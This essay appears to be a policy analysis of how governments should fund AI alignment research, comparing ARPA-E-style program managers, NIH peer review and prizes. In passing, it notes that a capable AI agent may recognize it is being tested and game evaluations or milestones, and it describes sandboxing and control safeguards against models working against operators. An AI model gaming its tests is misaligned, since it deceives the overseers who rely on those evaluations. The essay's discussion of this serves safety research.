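# Designing public research programs for technical AI safety: evidence from ARPA-style agencies, grants and prizes

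## What public programs for AI safety fund, and three ways to pay for research

Public research programs for technical AI safety are government schemes that pay scientists and engineers to make advanced AI systems behave as people intend, and to check that they do. Britain and the United States both run such programs. Most of the research concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies build. A government funding this research must decide who picks the problems, who gets the money and what happens when a project goes badly. Public funders in energy, defense and medicine have made the same decisions for decades, and economists have studied some of the results.

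### What alignment researchers work on

The field is usually called alignment research. It is technical work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it describes the aim as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight.

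The difficulty starts with training, which adjusts billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well on some measure. Developers don't write the rules the model follows, and they can't read off why it performs well. *AI Forge*, a guide by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) for university researchers, distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. The measure may not capture what people wanted, or it may be fine but something the model learned fails badly in a new situation.

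One response is interpretability research, which tries to work out which internal mechanisms produce a model's behavior. Suppose researchers notice that a certain pattern of internal activity appears whenever a model gives a false answer. To show that the pattern causes the false answers, rather than just correlating with them, they must intervene, for instance by suppressing it and seeing whether the model's answers change, and then predict what the model will do in an untested setting. According to DARPA, many current methods only find correlations. They also depend on experts who analyze each model by hand, which does not scale. Automating the analysis is risky because an automated system can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with what the model did.

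Another problem is how to supervise work that people cannot check. Developers train models partly on human judgments of their answers. If a model drafts a research plan whose flaws a specialist would need months to find, the person grading it can only reward what looks right. Computers can check some output, such as code and formal proofs, but not a judgment about which experiment is worth running. Researchers are therefore trying to get AI systems to help with the grading, and they then have to find out whether those systems are reliable. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a UK grant to build one such system, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

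Even a well-supervised model needs testing before release, but current tests are weak. DARPA judges that today's standard benchmarks do not credibly predict how an AI agent will perform in the real world. A capable agent can also learn that it is being tested and game the result. An average score is also a poor measure of rare, catastrophic failures.

Some researchers assume these efforts will partly fail, so they build sandboxes, restricted environments that limit what an AI agent can access whether or not anyone trusts it. DARPA counts this as "AI control", a term it uses for any technique that gets AI systems to carry out human intent reliably. Many researchers use the term only for safeguards meant to hold even when a model is working against its operators, so two funding calls for "AI control" may describe different kinds of research.

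### Why governments pay, and why they might not

The economic argument for public research money is much older than AI. Companies do less research than society would want because rivals and customers share in the benefits. On this basis, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that public money is justified where private firms would not do the same work.

Safety research fits the pattern fairly well. It yields mostly ideas and algorithms, which a competitor can copy cheaply from a published paper, while the company that found them has paid for the researchers and the failed experiments. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues from these spillovers and upfront costs that the market probably supplies too little exploratory safety research, and it calls public grants essential. But it acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the work ahead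 is exploratory and how much is incremental engineering. The argument is weaker for incremental engineering, since a company that fixes a fault in its own product keeps most of the gain.

Another cause of underspending is that AI systems can hurt people who neither made nor bought them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that lets users create intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The harm to the victim doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Competition makes the underspending worse, because a developer that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful one.

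Markets do not underspend on safety everywhere, though. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The product firms generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because they compete for customers. The provider may spend too little, because it does not collect all the value that its safety work creates. This result comes from game theory, not from data on real budgets, and the risks that motivate it include toxic output and misinformation as well as deliberate misuse. Still, it suggests that a shortfall is most likely at the companies that train the models, where much alignment work has to happen.

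Public programs also fund research on problems with almost no commercial payoff. Military and intelligence agencies want AI that can meet strict certification rules, act faster than people can supervise and work in settings where mistakes can kill people. DARPA argues that companies neglect these needs because meeting them brings no immediate profit. That argument helps DARPA justify its own program, and it covers national security, which is only part of what alignment researchers care about. DARPA's strategy is to take on the early risk until companies see a way to invest in the research themselves. If they never do, a funder would want to know whether the problem had no market or the research did not work.

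The main case against public funding is that AI companies are better placed to do the research. They own the frontier models and the computing power, and they employ many of the specialists. They also have a commercial motive. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* quotes the AI minister calling trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption, and a company that removed that barrier would profit. On this view, a public grant either pays for something a company would have done anyway or pays an outsider to do it with worse tools. OpenAI makes part of this argument in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, writing that frontier companies like itself are in a unique position to do research that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing. Grants are also not the only remedy for a market failure. *When Does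 Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that requiring AI developers to carry insurance could in effect force insurers or developers into a joint venture on safety research.

This objection is right about part of the field, but it is least convincing for theory and unfashionable approaches, where OpenAI itself disagrees with it. The company accepts that the labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry, and that independent work is worth having in case today's dominant methods do not scale as expected. It gave $7.5 million to a British government fund on those grounds, with no influence over which projects the fund selects. The gift was small for OpenAI and good publicity, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Companies that hire from the same pool and train similar models in similar ways will tend to miss the same problems. They also have much less reason to publish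 evidence that their products are unreliable than to make them reliable. Public money is easiest to defend for exploratory research and independent checks on the companies' claims, and hardest to defend for improvements that a company could develop on its own models and sell.

### Three ways to pay

ARPA-style agencies are public funders modeled on the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US Department of Defense set up in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and later renamed DARPA. They hire scientists and engineers as program managers, usually for three to five years. Azoulay and colleagues describe the job at DARPA and at ARPA-E, its counterpart for energy. The manager finds a technical problem, talks to researchers who might solve it, and pitches a program to the agency's leaders. If they approve, the manager picks the teams, called performers. An ARPA-E program might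 split $30 million among ten teams. The teams report every quarter, typically against milestones, which are technical results due by set dates. At a go/no-go review, the manager can stop a project that has missed its milestones.

Peer-reviewed grants, the method most academic scientists know best, leave most of these choices to researchers. Researchers propose their own problems within the field the funder has announced. Outside experts rate the proposals, and the funder pays for the highest-rated ones until the budget runs out. The winners then run their projects largely as they see fit.

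With a prize or challenge, the funder publishes a target and the rules for judging entries, then pays whoever meets them. The funder doesn't have to choose among teams in advance. Entrants bear the cost of their own attempts, even if they fail or come second. Britain's AI spending plans of October 2026 include £15 million for an AI challenge prize, as EconoTimes reported in *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

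| | Program run by a program manager | Peer-reviewed grant | Prize or challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem? | The program manager, with the agency's approval | The researcher, within a field the funder sets | The funder, in published rules |
| Who selects the team? | The program manager | The funder, mainly on outside experts' ratings | Nobody in advance; judges pick winners from the results |
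| Who steers the work? | The program manager and the team together | The researcher | Each entrant |
| When does the money arrive? | During the work, as long as the project continues | Mostly before or during the work | After the result |

Real programs mix these features. ARPA-E, for example, collects outside reviews but lets its program directors overrule them, and some competitions pay finalists along the way so that poorer teams can keep competing. The table is most useful for showing whose judgment a funder relies on. A program manager's mistake can ruin a whole program. A review panel spreads that risk over many people, but they may agree with each other too readily. With a prize, the funder doesn't have to predict which team will succeed, but whoever writes the rules must know beforehand what success looks like.

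### The main programs of 2025 and 2026

Three public efforts stand out.

- The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads with a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, as the AI Security Institute reports in *The Alignment Project*.
- Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), pays for tools that let AI agents produce software with mathematical proofs of its correctness, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.
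- AI Forge, a joint effort of DARPA, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, plans several university projects a year at $750,000 to $3 million or more each, according to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026).

These programs are small by the standards of science funding. The NSF alone invests over $700 million a year in AI research of all kinds, according to its page *Super Intelligence* (a presidential order of September 2026 directed the agency to adopt that term). In Britain, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but this has to cover testing and technical standards as well as research.

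How much to spend on AI safety depends on how large one thinks the danger is. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. At a value of $10 million per life saved, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls somewhere in the next twenty years, spreading that sum over the period gives about 5% of GDP a year. Jones's fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios it covers, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States, 1% is roughly $300 billion. These figures depend on how far the spending reduces the risk, and nobody has a good estimate of that for alignment research. The calculation is a reason to take the subject seriously, but it does not show that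 a public program could spend such sums well.

### Why alignment is hard to fund

Funders find a program easier to run when they can state its goal as a number. ARPA-E's 2010 program on electricity storage required every proposal to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, and the battery industry later adopted that figure as a benchmark. Azoulay and colleagues treat measurable goals as a condition for using the ARPA model. They name the US BRAIN Initiative, a federal effort to understand the human brain, as a possible poor fit because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand a brain. Interpretability researchers have a similar problem with artificial neural networks. In alignment research, a model may also pass a test because it recognizes that it is being tested, so a team can meet its milestone without reducing the danger. The AI Security Institute warns that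 methods that work on today's models may not work on future ones.

Researchers also need frontier models to work on. Some of the behavior that worries them appears only in very capable systems, and studying a model's internals requires its parameters, which the leading companies mostly keep private. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, inspect and modify, are a partial but improving substitute. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. The comparison covers only cybersecurity, and a university group still needs computing power to run experiments on these models.

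The last difficulty is that these programs depend on the AI companies. In its early decades DARPA could often develop technology with the military as the main customer. That has become harder as the military's share of demand for computers and chips has shrunk, and the agency now has to influence industries that sell mostly to others. Alignment funders start from that weaker position. Governments do not train the frontier models, so the research changes little unless companies adopt it or regulators require them to. The companies also control access to the models, and they have become partners in the programs. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI back the Alignment Project. Eight frontier AI companies joined the January 2026 workshop where participants agreed on AI Forge's research problems, so the companies had a say in what weaknesses public researchers will look for in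 their systems.

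## Evidence on programs run by program managers

Most of the better evidence on the ARPA model comes from ARPA-E, which has funded energy research since 2009, though governments that want to copy the model usually cite DARPA and the internet. ARPA-E gave a few researchers access to its files, which record how outside experts scored each proposal, which proposals the agency chose, and what the chosen teams produced in their first few years. The files do not record what happened to the ideas the agency rejected, which limits what anyone can conclude from them.

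### From hiring to the last review

New programs at ARPA-E arose almost solely from ideas that candidates pitched while applying to be program managers, according to the National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E*, part of a 2017 review of the agency. ARPA-E calls these managers program directors and can hire them without following civil service rules.

The new manager then spends months on what the agency calls a deep dive, reading the literature, visiting laboratories and companies, and looking for a technical problem that neither industry nor another federal program is working on. One early manager spent six months consulting power grid specialists. Managers also try their ideas on colleagues elsewhere in the Department of Energy. One manager considered blank stares and the reply "that will never work" to be good signs.

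Next the manager holds a workshop for scientists, engineers and business people, and asks them what performance target would be ambitious but reachable. The resulting plan goes to the agency's other program managers, who criticize it in a debate the agency calls "constructive confrontation". In the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* (2017), several former managers say the worst outcome is a pitch that nobody challenges. If the plan survives, the agency's director approves it. Azoulay and colleagues point out that this process can take up to 18 months of a three-year contract, so a manager typically creates only one program.

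The agency then publishes a call for proposals with numerical targets. In a 2014 call on solar power, it sought arrays that captured more than 30% of the sun's energy, cost less than $125 per square meter and stood less than 2.5 centimeters high. Applicants first send a short concept paper, which outside experts score, and the agency encourages the most promising to write a full proposal. By the end of 2015 it had received 10,227 concept papers, and about 5% of applicants got through both rounds. Reviewers score full proposals from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, qualifications and management plan, and applicants may respond to their criticism. A board, usually chaired by the program manager, recommends which proposals to fund, and the agency's director nearly always agrees.

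The winners negotiate terms for about three months. The manager works backward from the hoped-for result to set a series of milestones, with the first go/no-go decision usually early in the second year. The agency sets aside each project's whole budget at the start, so a team that is on schedule can continue even if Congress later cuts the agency's funding. The manager meets the team every quarter and rates the project green, yellow or red. Most projects end after about three years, and other funders then have to take over.

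ARPA-E awards about a third of its money through open calls, which skip the design stage and let applicants choose the technology, so that the agency can find good ideas its managers have not thought of. Its first call, in 2009, drew 3,700 concept papers, and the agency made its first awards within six months of receiving its budget.

DARPA follows much the same steps, except that its managers can pick teams without outside review. ARPA-E collects reviews because clean energy attracts more political scrutiny than defense does. Those reviews incidentally gave researchers the records they needed.

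### Four elements, and whether they need each other

Azoulay and colleagues reduce the model to four elements:

- Organizational flexibility: the agency reports to the top of its department, has few layers of management, and can hire people and sign contracts quickly.
- Bottom-up program design: program managers decide which technical problems to attack, instead of following a plan from above.
- Discretion in project selection: managers choose the teams on their own judgment, whatever reviewers think.
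- Active project management: managers keep control after the money goes out, and can change a project's goals, budget and schedule or stop it.

They propose that adopting any one of these elements makes the others more valuable to adopt. A manager who can fund a risky project but cannot redirect or stop it has no protection against a bad choice. The powers also require the same kind of person. Someone able enough to design a program will expect to choose the teams as well, and may not leave a university or company for a job without that authority.

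Economists have found complementary practices of this kind in private companies. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the argument about research agencies is still a proposal. Testing it would require agencies that adopted some elements without the rest.

Strict milestones cannot have been necessary for the early work on which DARPA's reputation rests. The agency emphasized milestones and go/no-go reviews heavily under two directors, George Heilmeier (1975–1977) and Tony Tether (2001–2008), but it was already supporting the research behind the internet and satellite navigation in the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1960s and 1990s, it relied on broad announcements and on backing the right people. Research teams had to report every quarter under both approaches. The powers to design programs and choose teams are more likely to have been necessary for the early work.

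### Whom managers fund when they can overrule reviewers

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) tests whether ARPA-E's program managers use their power to overrule reviewers by comparing the agency's choices with those a ranking by review score would have produced. It uses scores for 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, with about three reviews each, and excludes open calls, where several managers choose together.

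ARPA-E launched the BEEST program in 2010 to find better batteries for electric vehicles. A typical lithium-ion battery system then cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour of storage. The program's target was a system that cost $250 or less per kilowatt-hour and held more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram. In Goldstein and Kearney's data, 74 teams submitted full proposals and the agency funded 9.

ARPA-E funded nine of the 74 proposals, choosing from across the full range of average review scores, and many of its choices ranked below the top nine. Goldstein and Kearney call these "promoted" projects, meaning that a manager funded them although their review scores would have ruled them out. Each promotion displaced a proposal from the top nine.

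One reason to fund proposals out of score order is to vary the technical approaches in a program. The BEEST portfolio included new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries that did not use lithium. If the nine best-scoring proposals had all relied on the same chemistry, a single technical obstacle could have made the whole program fail. The manager was better placed than the reviewers to see that problem, because the manager saw every proposal while the typical reviewer in the data scored only six.

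Program managers across the agency routinely promoted proposals from below the line. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% had average scores below it. The share is 52% if proposals are ranked by their lowest score and 47% if ranked by their highest. Scores still influenced managers' choices. If managers had ignored them, about 69% of funded projects would have come from below the line, in line with the share of full proposals the agency rejected. An extra point of average score raised a proposal's chance of funding by about 19 percentage points, less than half the effect that strict ranking would have had.

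Of two proposals with the same average score, managers were also more likely to fund the one whose reviewers disagreed more. Having a champion, a reviewer who rated the proposal highly, seems to have mattered. An extra point on the highest score raised the chance of funding by about 16 percentage points, while an extra point on the lowest score made no detectable difference. The preference for divided reviews looks smaller after also accounting for the median score, since managers mostly agreed with the majority of reviewers. It is clearer among proposals with at least three reviews.

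Some managers told Goldstein and Kearney that they skipped the scores and read the comments, so the two researchers tested whether particular words in the reviews predicted funding. Of the fifteen words they report, only "creative" made a clear difference among proposals with equal average scores. But it appeared in just 2% of reviews, and with fifteen words tested, one could easily stand out by chance. A more reliable finding is that scores for technical merit and impact predicted funding while scores for qualifications and management plans hardly did, so managers seem to have given more weight to the ideas than to the applicants' credentials.

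None of this establishes why a manager chose a given proposal. The manager may have chosen it because a reviewer was enthusiastic, or because the manager liked the same things the reviewer did. Managers also used their discretion differently, even within this one small agency. Some told Goldstein and Kearney that they mixed safe and risky projects, while others wanted only risky ones. In the National Academies' separate analysis, the share of projects that were promoted ranged from about 30% in one program to 91% in another.

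### Did the promoted projects do well?

Promoted projects did about as well as the others on most short-term measures. Goldstein and Kearney looked at whether each project led to a publication, a patent application or some sign of commercial interest, such as private investment or a new company, and whether it led to at least one of these or all three. They compared projects on these five measures using three definitions of promotion, and thirteen of the fifteen comparisons showed no significant difference.

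The two exceptions both involved projects with a low score from at least one reviewer. These projects were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any output. Fifteen tests will produce one or two such results by chance, so the differences may not be real. But harsh reviews may also sometimes contain useful information about a project's prospects.

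"About as well" is a loose description, because it rests on only 165 projects. The estimates are compatible with promoted projects being anywhere from roughly 20 percentage points less likely to file a patent application to 25 points more likely. A 20-point shortfall would be large, since only 42% of all the projects had a patent application. The data therefore rule out a drastic drop in performance when reviewers are overruled, but not a substantial one.

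A more basic problem is that nobody observed what happened to the rejected proposals. Testing whether managers choose better than reviewers would require comparing the projects that managers promoted with the high-scoring proposals those projects displaced. Goldstein and Kearney could compare the promoted projects only with high-scoring proposals that managers had also chosen.

The BEEST program funded nine of 74 proposals. Some of the 65 it rejected had scored above the cutoff, and those applicants may have found money elsewhere and built better batteries, or they may have made no progress. The National Academies' *Technical Assessment* (2017) reports that 60% of BEEST projects had produced a patent, at a time when most ARPA-E programs had produced none. But BEEST was one of the agency's oldest programs, and a patent took four years on average, so its projects had had more time to produce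 one. Even if all nine had succeeded, that would not show whether the reviewers' top nine proposals would have done worse.

Low-scoring projects that managers selected didn't consistently do worse than high-scoring ones. They usually should have if reviewers' average scores were a good guide to quality. Either the scores carried little information about short-term results, or managers were good at finding the exceptions. In both cases, a funder loses little by letting a capable manager depart from the ranking, at least when the aim is to fund varied and risky projects.

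### Twenty-five startups

Following companies after they leave a program partly solves this problem, because public records also cover rejected applicants. In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues compared 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with more than 1,200 other American clean-technology companies of similar age. The comparison group included rejected applicants and companies with grants from the Department of Energy's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, which supports more established technology.

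The ARPA-E startups later filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies (plausible range 1.5 to 3.2 times), after adjusting for each company's age, line of business, earlier patents and earlier venture funding.

The ARPA-E startups were not significantly more likely than similar companies to survive, be sold or go public, and they did not raise significantly more venture capital. With only 25 companies, the estimates are again very uncertain. The data fit anything from 30% less venture capital than similar companies to five times as much, so a real commercial benefit could easily have gone undetected.

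The patent result could be a treatment effect, in which the award made the companies more inventive through the money, the manager's technical advice or the pressure of regular reviews. It could also be a selection effect, in which managers picked companies that would have invented more anyway. More than half of the ARPA-E startups already had a patent and venture funding before the award. Among the rejected applicants in the sample, 38% had a patent and 18% had venture funding.

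Goldstein and colleagues narrowed the possible explanations for the patenting advantage but could not settle on one. Rejected applicants patented no more than other companies, so the advantage is not simply due to inventive companies being more likely to apply. Companies with ordinary energy grants showed no advantage, which suggests that public money alone does not explain it. Adjusting for past patents removes the most obvious form of selection, but managers also read the proposals and talked to the teams, and they may have noticed promise that does not appear in any database. The study of ARPA-E's selection supports this possibility, since much of the choice depended on something other than review scores.

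If the program helps teams invent more, the public gets inventions that would not otherwise exist. If it only selects good teams, the agency has paid for patents they would have produced anyway. ARPA-E also celebrates patents, so its managers may have encouraged teams to file more of them for the same amount of invention.

A lottery among qualified applicants would separate the two effects. A regression discontinuity would do so more roughly, by comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff, where luck plays a large part in who gets funded. This second method is very hard to use at ARPA-E because program managers pick projects from all over the ranking, which leaves no clean cutoff. A new agency that gives its managers the same freedom will also have trouble showing that it is effective, unless it randomizes some funding decisions from the start.

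ARPA-E looks better when its winners are compared with rejected applicants. The rejected companies raised venture capital at roughly a tenth of the rate of similar companies, and did significantly worse than the winners. Perhaps companies with unusually risky plans apply to ARPA-E, and an award lets the winners catch up with similar companies. Or the managers may have turned down the weaker companies. The rejected group was also unusual because it came from a public list of unfunded applicants whom the agency wanted to encourage, which covered only 18% of the applications it had rejected.

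People close to ARPA-E objected to the study. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020), an agency spokesperson said the study left out companies that grew from university projects, such as the battery maker QuantumScape, which was about to go public at a valuation of $3.3 billion. David Danielson, ARPA-E's first program director and by then a venture investor, said the study also omitted $230 million in venture funding, and that the sale of a startup is more often a sign of failure than of success. Goldstein replied that, to keep the comparison fair, the study had to start with companies that existed at the time of the awards.

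Leaving out university spin-offs probably hides some of ARPA-E's biggest successes, but a fair comparison that included them would also have to include every other funder's spin-offs. Danielson preferred to count companies worth $1 billion or more. He counted three that had come out of ARPA-E-sponsored projects, worth $8.5 billion together, against $3.3 billion of agency spending. This comparison credits ARPA-E with the companies' entire value, although other investors also funded them. It also uses valuations from 2020, which reflect investors' expectations rather than returns to taxpayers. Danielson's firm had invested in ten ARPA-E startups, including QuantumScape.

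### The National Academies' verdict

Congress ordered the fullest official review of ARPA-E after the agency had operated for six years. The review panel was frustrated at having to judge projects before their results were in, according to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*. The panel concluded that the agency was not failing and did not need reform, but warned that there was little evidence yet of transformed technologies and that pressure for quick successes could do harm.

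ARPA-E had favorable numbers when the National Academies compared it with two other parts of the Department of Energy: the Office of Science, which funds basic research, and the efficiency and renewables office.

| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | Efficiency and renewables office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one publication | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
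| Money awarded per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

ARPA-E's lead over the Office of Science in publications disappears after adjusting for the size and length of awards. Its lead in patents is firmer, but is partly to be expected because ARPA-E was built to produce technology and the Office of Science was built to produce science. The table best supports the finding that ARPA-E's teams published as much as basic researchers while patenting more than applied researchers.

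The National Academies panel claimed more about manager discretion than its data supported. It wrote that there was strong and consistent evidence that ARPA-E's selection process can yield results at least as good as those of a process with less discretion. But the panel noted in the same chapter that too few projects had finished for a proper statistical test, and it had no results for rejected proposals. Its formal finding was more careful, concluding that discretion lets the agency fund riskier projects, with no sign of worse performance in the short term.

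The panel noted two weaknesses that are relevant to the design of new programs. It praised the management and project mix of SWITCHES, a program on new semiconductor materials for power electronics, but most of the major industrial companies had not taken part, which left few firms able to manufacture the technology if it worked. ARPA-E also hoped that its workshops and meetings would bring separate fields together permanently. Some of its programs did get specialists talking who had ignored each other, but the panel found little sign that these groups would last after the funding ended.

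Agreement among the studies so far is also weaker support than it looks, because they come from overlapping teams using much of the same data on ARPA-E's early years. The National Academies had themselves recommended creating the agency. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the panel that reviewed it, and Goldstein and Kearney did the panel's statistical work as consultants. Goldstein then led the startup study, and Kearney has invested in companies with ARPA-E funding. They disclose all of this, and the numbers may be sound.

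### Weaker imitations

The National Academies describe two disappointing attempts before ARPA-E to copy DARPA or to fund long shots in energy.

The Department of Energy ran an Advanced Energy Projects division from 1977 to 2000 to support novel, high-risk ideas. The division was deep inside the department and had to follow ordinary civil service rules. In the mid-1990s its budget was only $10 million to $11 million a year. It never produced the transformational results it was meant to, and the department wound it down.

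Congress created the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency in 2002 and gave it a mandate much like DARPA's. The Department of Homeland Security limited the agency to conventional projects of moderate risk for most of its existence. William Bonvillian, an analyst of the ARPA model, testified to Congress in 2007 that budget and policy officials elsewhere in the department effectively made all the agency's funding decisions. The agency's budget that year was $38 million, about 1% of DARPA's.

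Both cases fit the bundle argument, since each organization had an ambitious mission but lacked the freedom to pursue it. A simpler explanation, that neither had much money, fits equally well. An agency that can fund only a few projects will probably miss the rare big success, however much freedom its managers have. These two cases cannot separate the effects of autonomy from those of budget. They do show that the name and the legal mandate are not enough, and that a parent department can take away an agency's independence without changing the law.

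A smaller example supports the bundle argument more directly. The Department of Energy's electricity office admired how ARPA-E's managers harshly criticize each other's plans in internal debates. According to the National Academies, the office found the practice hard to adopt because its own managers had been there for many years and had built up constituencies. Open criticism of program plans seems to depend on short terms in this case. This is one office's account, but it provides a mechanism, unlike the examples of the failed agencies.

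### DARPA's famous successes

People who discuss the ARPA model tend to focus on the internet, satellite navigation and stealth aircraft, and rarely mention these disappointments. Judging the model by its famous successes is survivorship bias, because it leaves out both DARPA's failed projects and the agencies that tried something similar and faded.

The bias is hard to correct with the available records. One well-known list of successes comes from a report that DARPA commissioned for its own fiftieth anniversary. As of 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom DARPA had ever let into its archives. Without a list of everything the agency funded, nobody can calculate what share of its managers' projects succeeded.

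The ARPANET was the computer network that led to the internet. Its program manager, Robert Taylor, passed over the defense contractor Raytheon and gave the contract to a team he had helped assemble, partly because he thought it was a better cultural fit. This may be the best single example in favor of manager discretion, though an auditor would probably object to such a decision. It also doesn't show how often such choices succeed, because there is no record of the managers who chose on cultural fit and got nothing for it.

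Defenders of DARPA reasonably reply that failures hardly matter, because the returns to research are so uneven that one success like the internet could pay for thousands of failed projects. Counting failures therefore doesn't refute the model. But to support the model, its defenders need to estimate the return on all of DARPA's spending, including the failures, and what another funding method would have achieved with the same money. No such estimate exists for DARPA. A young agency's results can't supply one either. ARPA-E had funded 471 projects by the end of 2015, and if one project in a thousand transformed an industry, an agency with that many projects would more likely than not have had no such success.

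It is also unclear which features of DARPA explain its successes. The National Academies attribute the internet, satellite navigation and autonomous vehicles to long cultivation of research communities rather than to any single program. DARPA has paid for research on replacements for silicon chips for decades, far longer than a program manager's three-to-five-year term, and industry took a serious interest only after silicon began to approach its limits. A country that copied the short terms without the long commitment might leave out what made DARPA successful. DARPA also benefited from having the US military as a customer that needed the technology and could buy it, which a new agency cannot arrange for itself.

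Some evidence on DARPA avoids the bias because it does not begin with successes. Azoulay and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Colatat, who found that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with DARPA funding were more likely to form new collaborations than colleagues funded by other agencies. This supports the claim that DARPA's managers bring together people who would not otherwise have worked together, but it does not show whether those collaborations produced better technology.

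### From batteries to alignment

The findings on selection probably apply best to AI safety. Alignment researchers disagree about which approaches will work on future systems, so averaging their scores could favor the proposals that the fewest reviewers object to. A manager who considers the whole portfolio and can fund a proposal with one strong supporter could keep several approaches going. ARPA-E's experience suggests that the short-term downside is modest.

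Reviews offer less protection against a manager's mistakes in alignment research. The manager of a battery project finds out within a few quarters whether the team has reached its target energy density. An alignment team can meet its milestones with a model that recognizes when it is being tested, so a poorly chosen project could pass every review and use up its full budget. If the bundle argument is right, managers' freedom to choose projects is worth less when they cannot tell how the projects are going.

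The published measures of success also transfer badly to AI safety, because patents and venture capital are weak evidence of whether a safety method works. SWITCHES is a closer parallel. Its teams did good work, but the companies that would have had to use it were missing, and an alignment program faces that risk from the start.

Speed is another difference. If a manager spends 18 months designing a program and several more on the call, selection and contracts, research may start nearly two years after the manager chose the problem. ARPA-E could tolerate this delay because batteries improve slowly. In AI, the models a program was designed to study could be several generations old before its teams received any money. ARPA-E's first call, which went from budget to awards in six months, is the better precedent for the opening round of an alignment program.

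## Evidence on peer-reviewed grants

At most public research funders, outside reviews largely decide who gets the money, whereas ARPA-E's managers can disregard them. Researchers have studied peer review far more than they have studied program managers, mostly with data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research. The NIH has scored applications in much the same way for decades and has let researchers match the scores to grantees' later publications.

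### From ratings to awards

The NIH sends each application to a committee of scientists in the field. Up to three members read it closely and give it preliminary scores, and the committee then drops nearly half of the applications without discussing them. It debates the rest at a meeting, after which every member scores each one anonymously. The agency averages those scores and converts the average into a percentile rank. An application at the 10th percentile scored better than about 90% of the others. Each of the NIH's institutes funds applications in rank order until its budget runs out.

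Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) report in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* that the NIH funding cutoff, known as the payline, seldom goes beyond the 20th percentile and had recently been near the 10th at some institutes. Staff can make exceptions, and in 2003–2007, 13% of the NIH's main project grants went to applications that had missed the payline. Without an exception, when the payline is near the 10th percentile, an application at the 9th might receive years of funding while one at the 12th receives nothing. Review panels therefore have to distinguish strong proposals from slightly less strong ones, as well as identify bad ones.

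### Do better scores lead to better research?

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest test in 2015, using more than 130,000 project grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. According to the summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-on patents. Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, grants and institution. The reviewers apparently noticed something in the proposals that a CV would not have shown.

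Fang and colleagues objected that many of these grants would have no chance of funding today, because the sample included scores worse than the 40th percentile. They reanalyzed the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better and found that percentile explained only about 1% of the variation in output. If the NIH had been able to fund only half of these grants and had picked them by percentile, a grant that went on to be in the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being picked, compared with 50% under random selection. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned clearly more citations than the rest, but even among grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

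These two results are compatible. In the reanalysis, each percentile point went with about 10 fewer citations, so a 10-point gap meant roughly 100 fewer, which is large compared with the sample's median of about 128 per grant. But citations vary so much from grant to grant that the gap barely helps predict how a particular project will turn out. An agency that funds thousands of projects can still benefit from a small average advantage, even though the decision is close to chance for one applicant near the payline. The 10-citation figure may also be too high because it doesn't account for the year of the award. Newer papers tend to collect more citations, and newer grants have better ranks because budgets have tightened.

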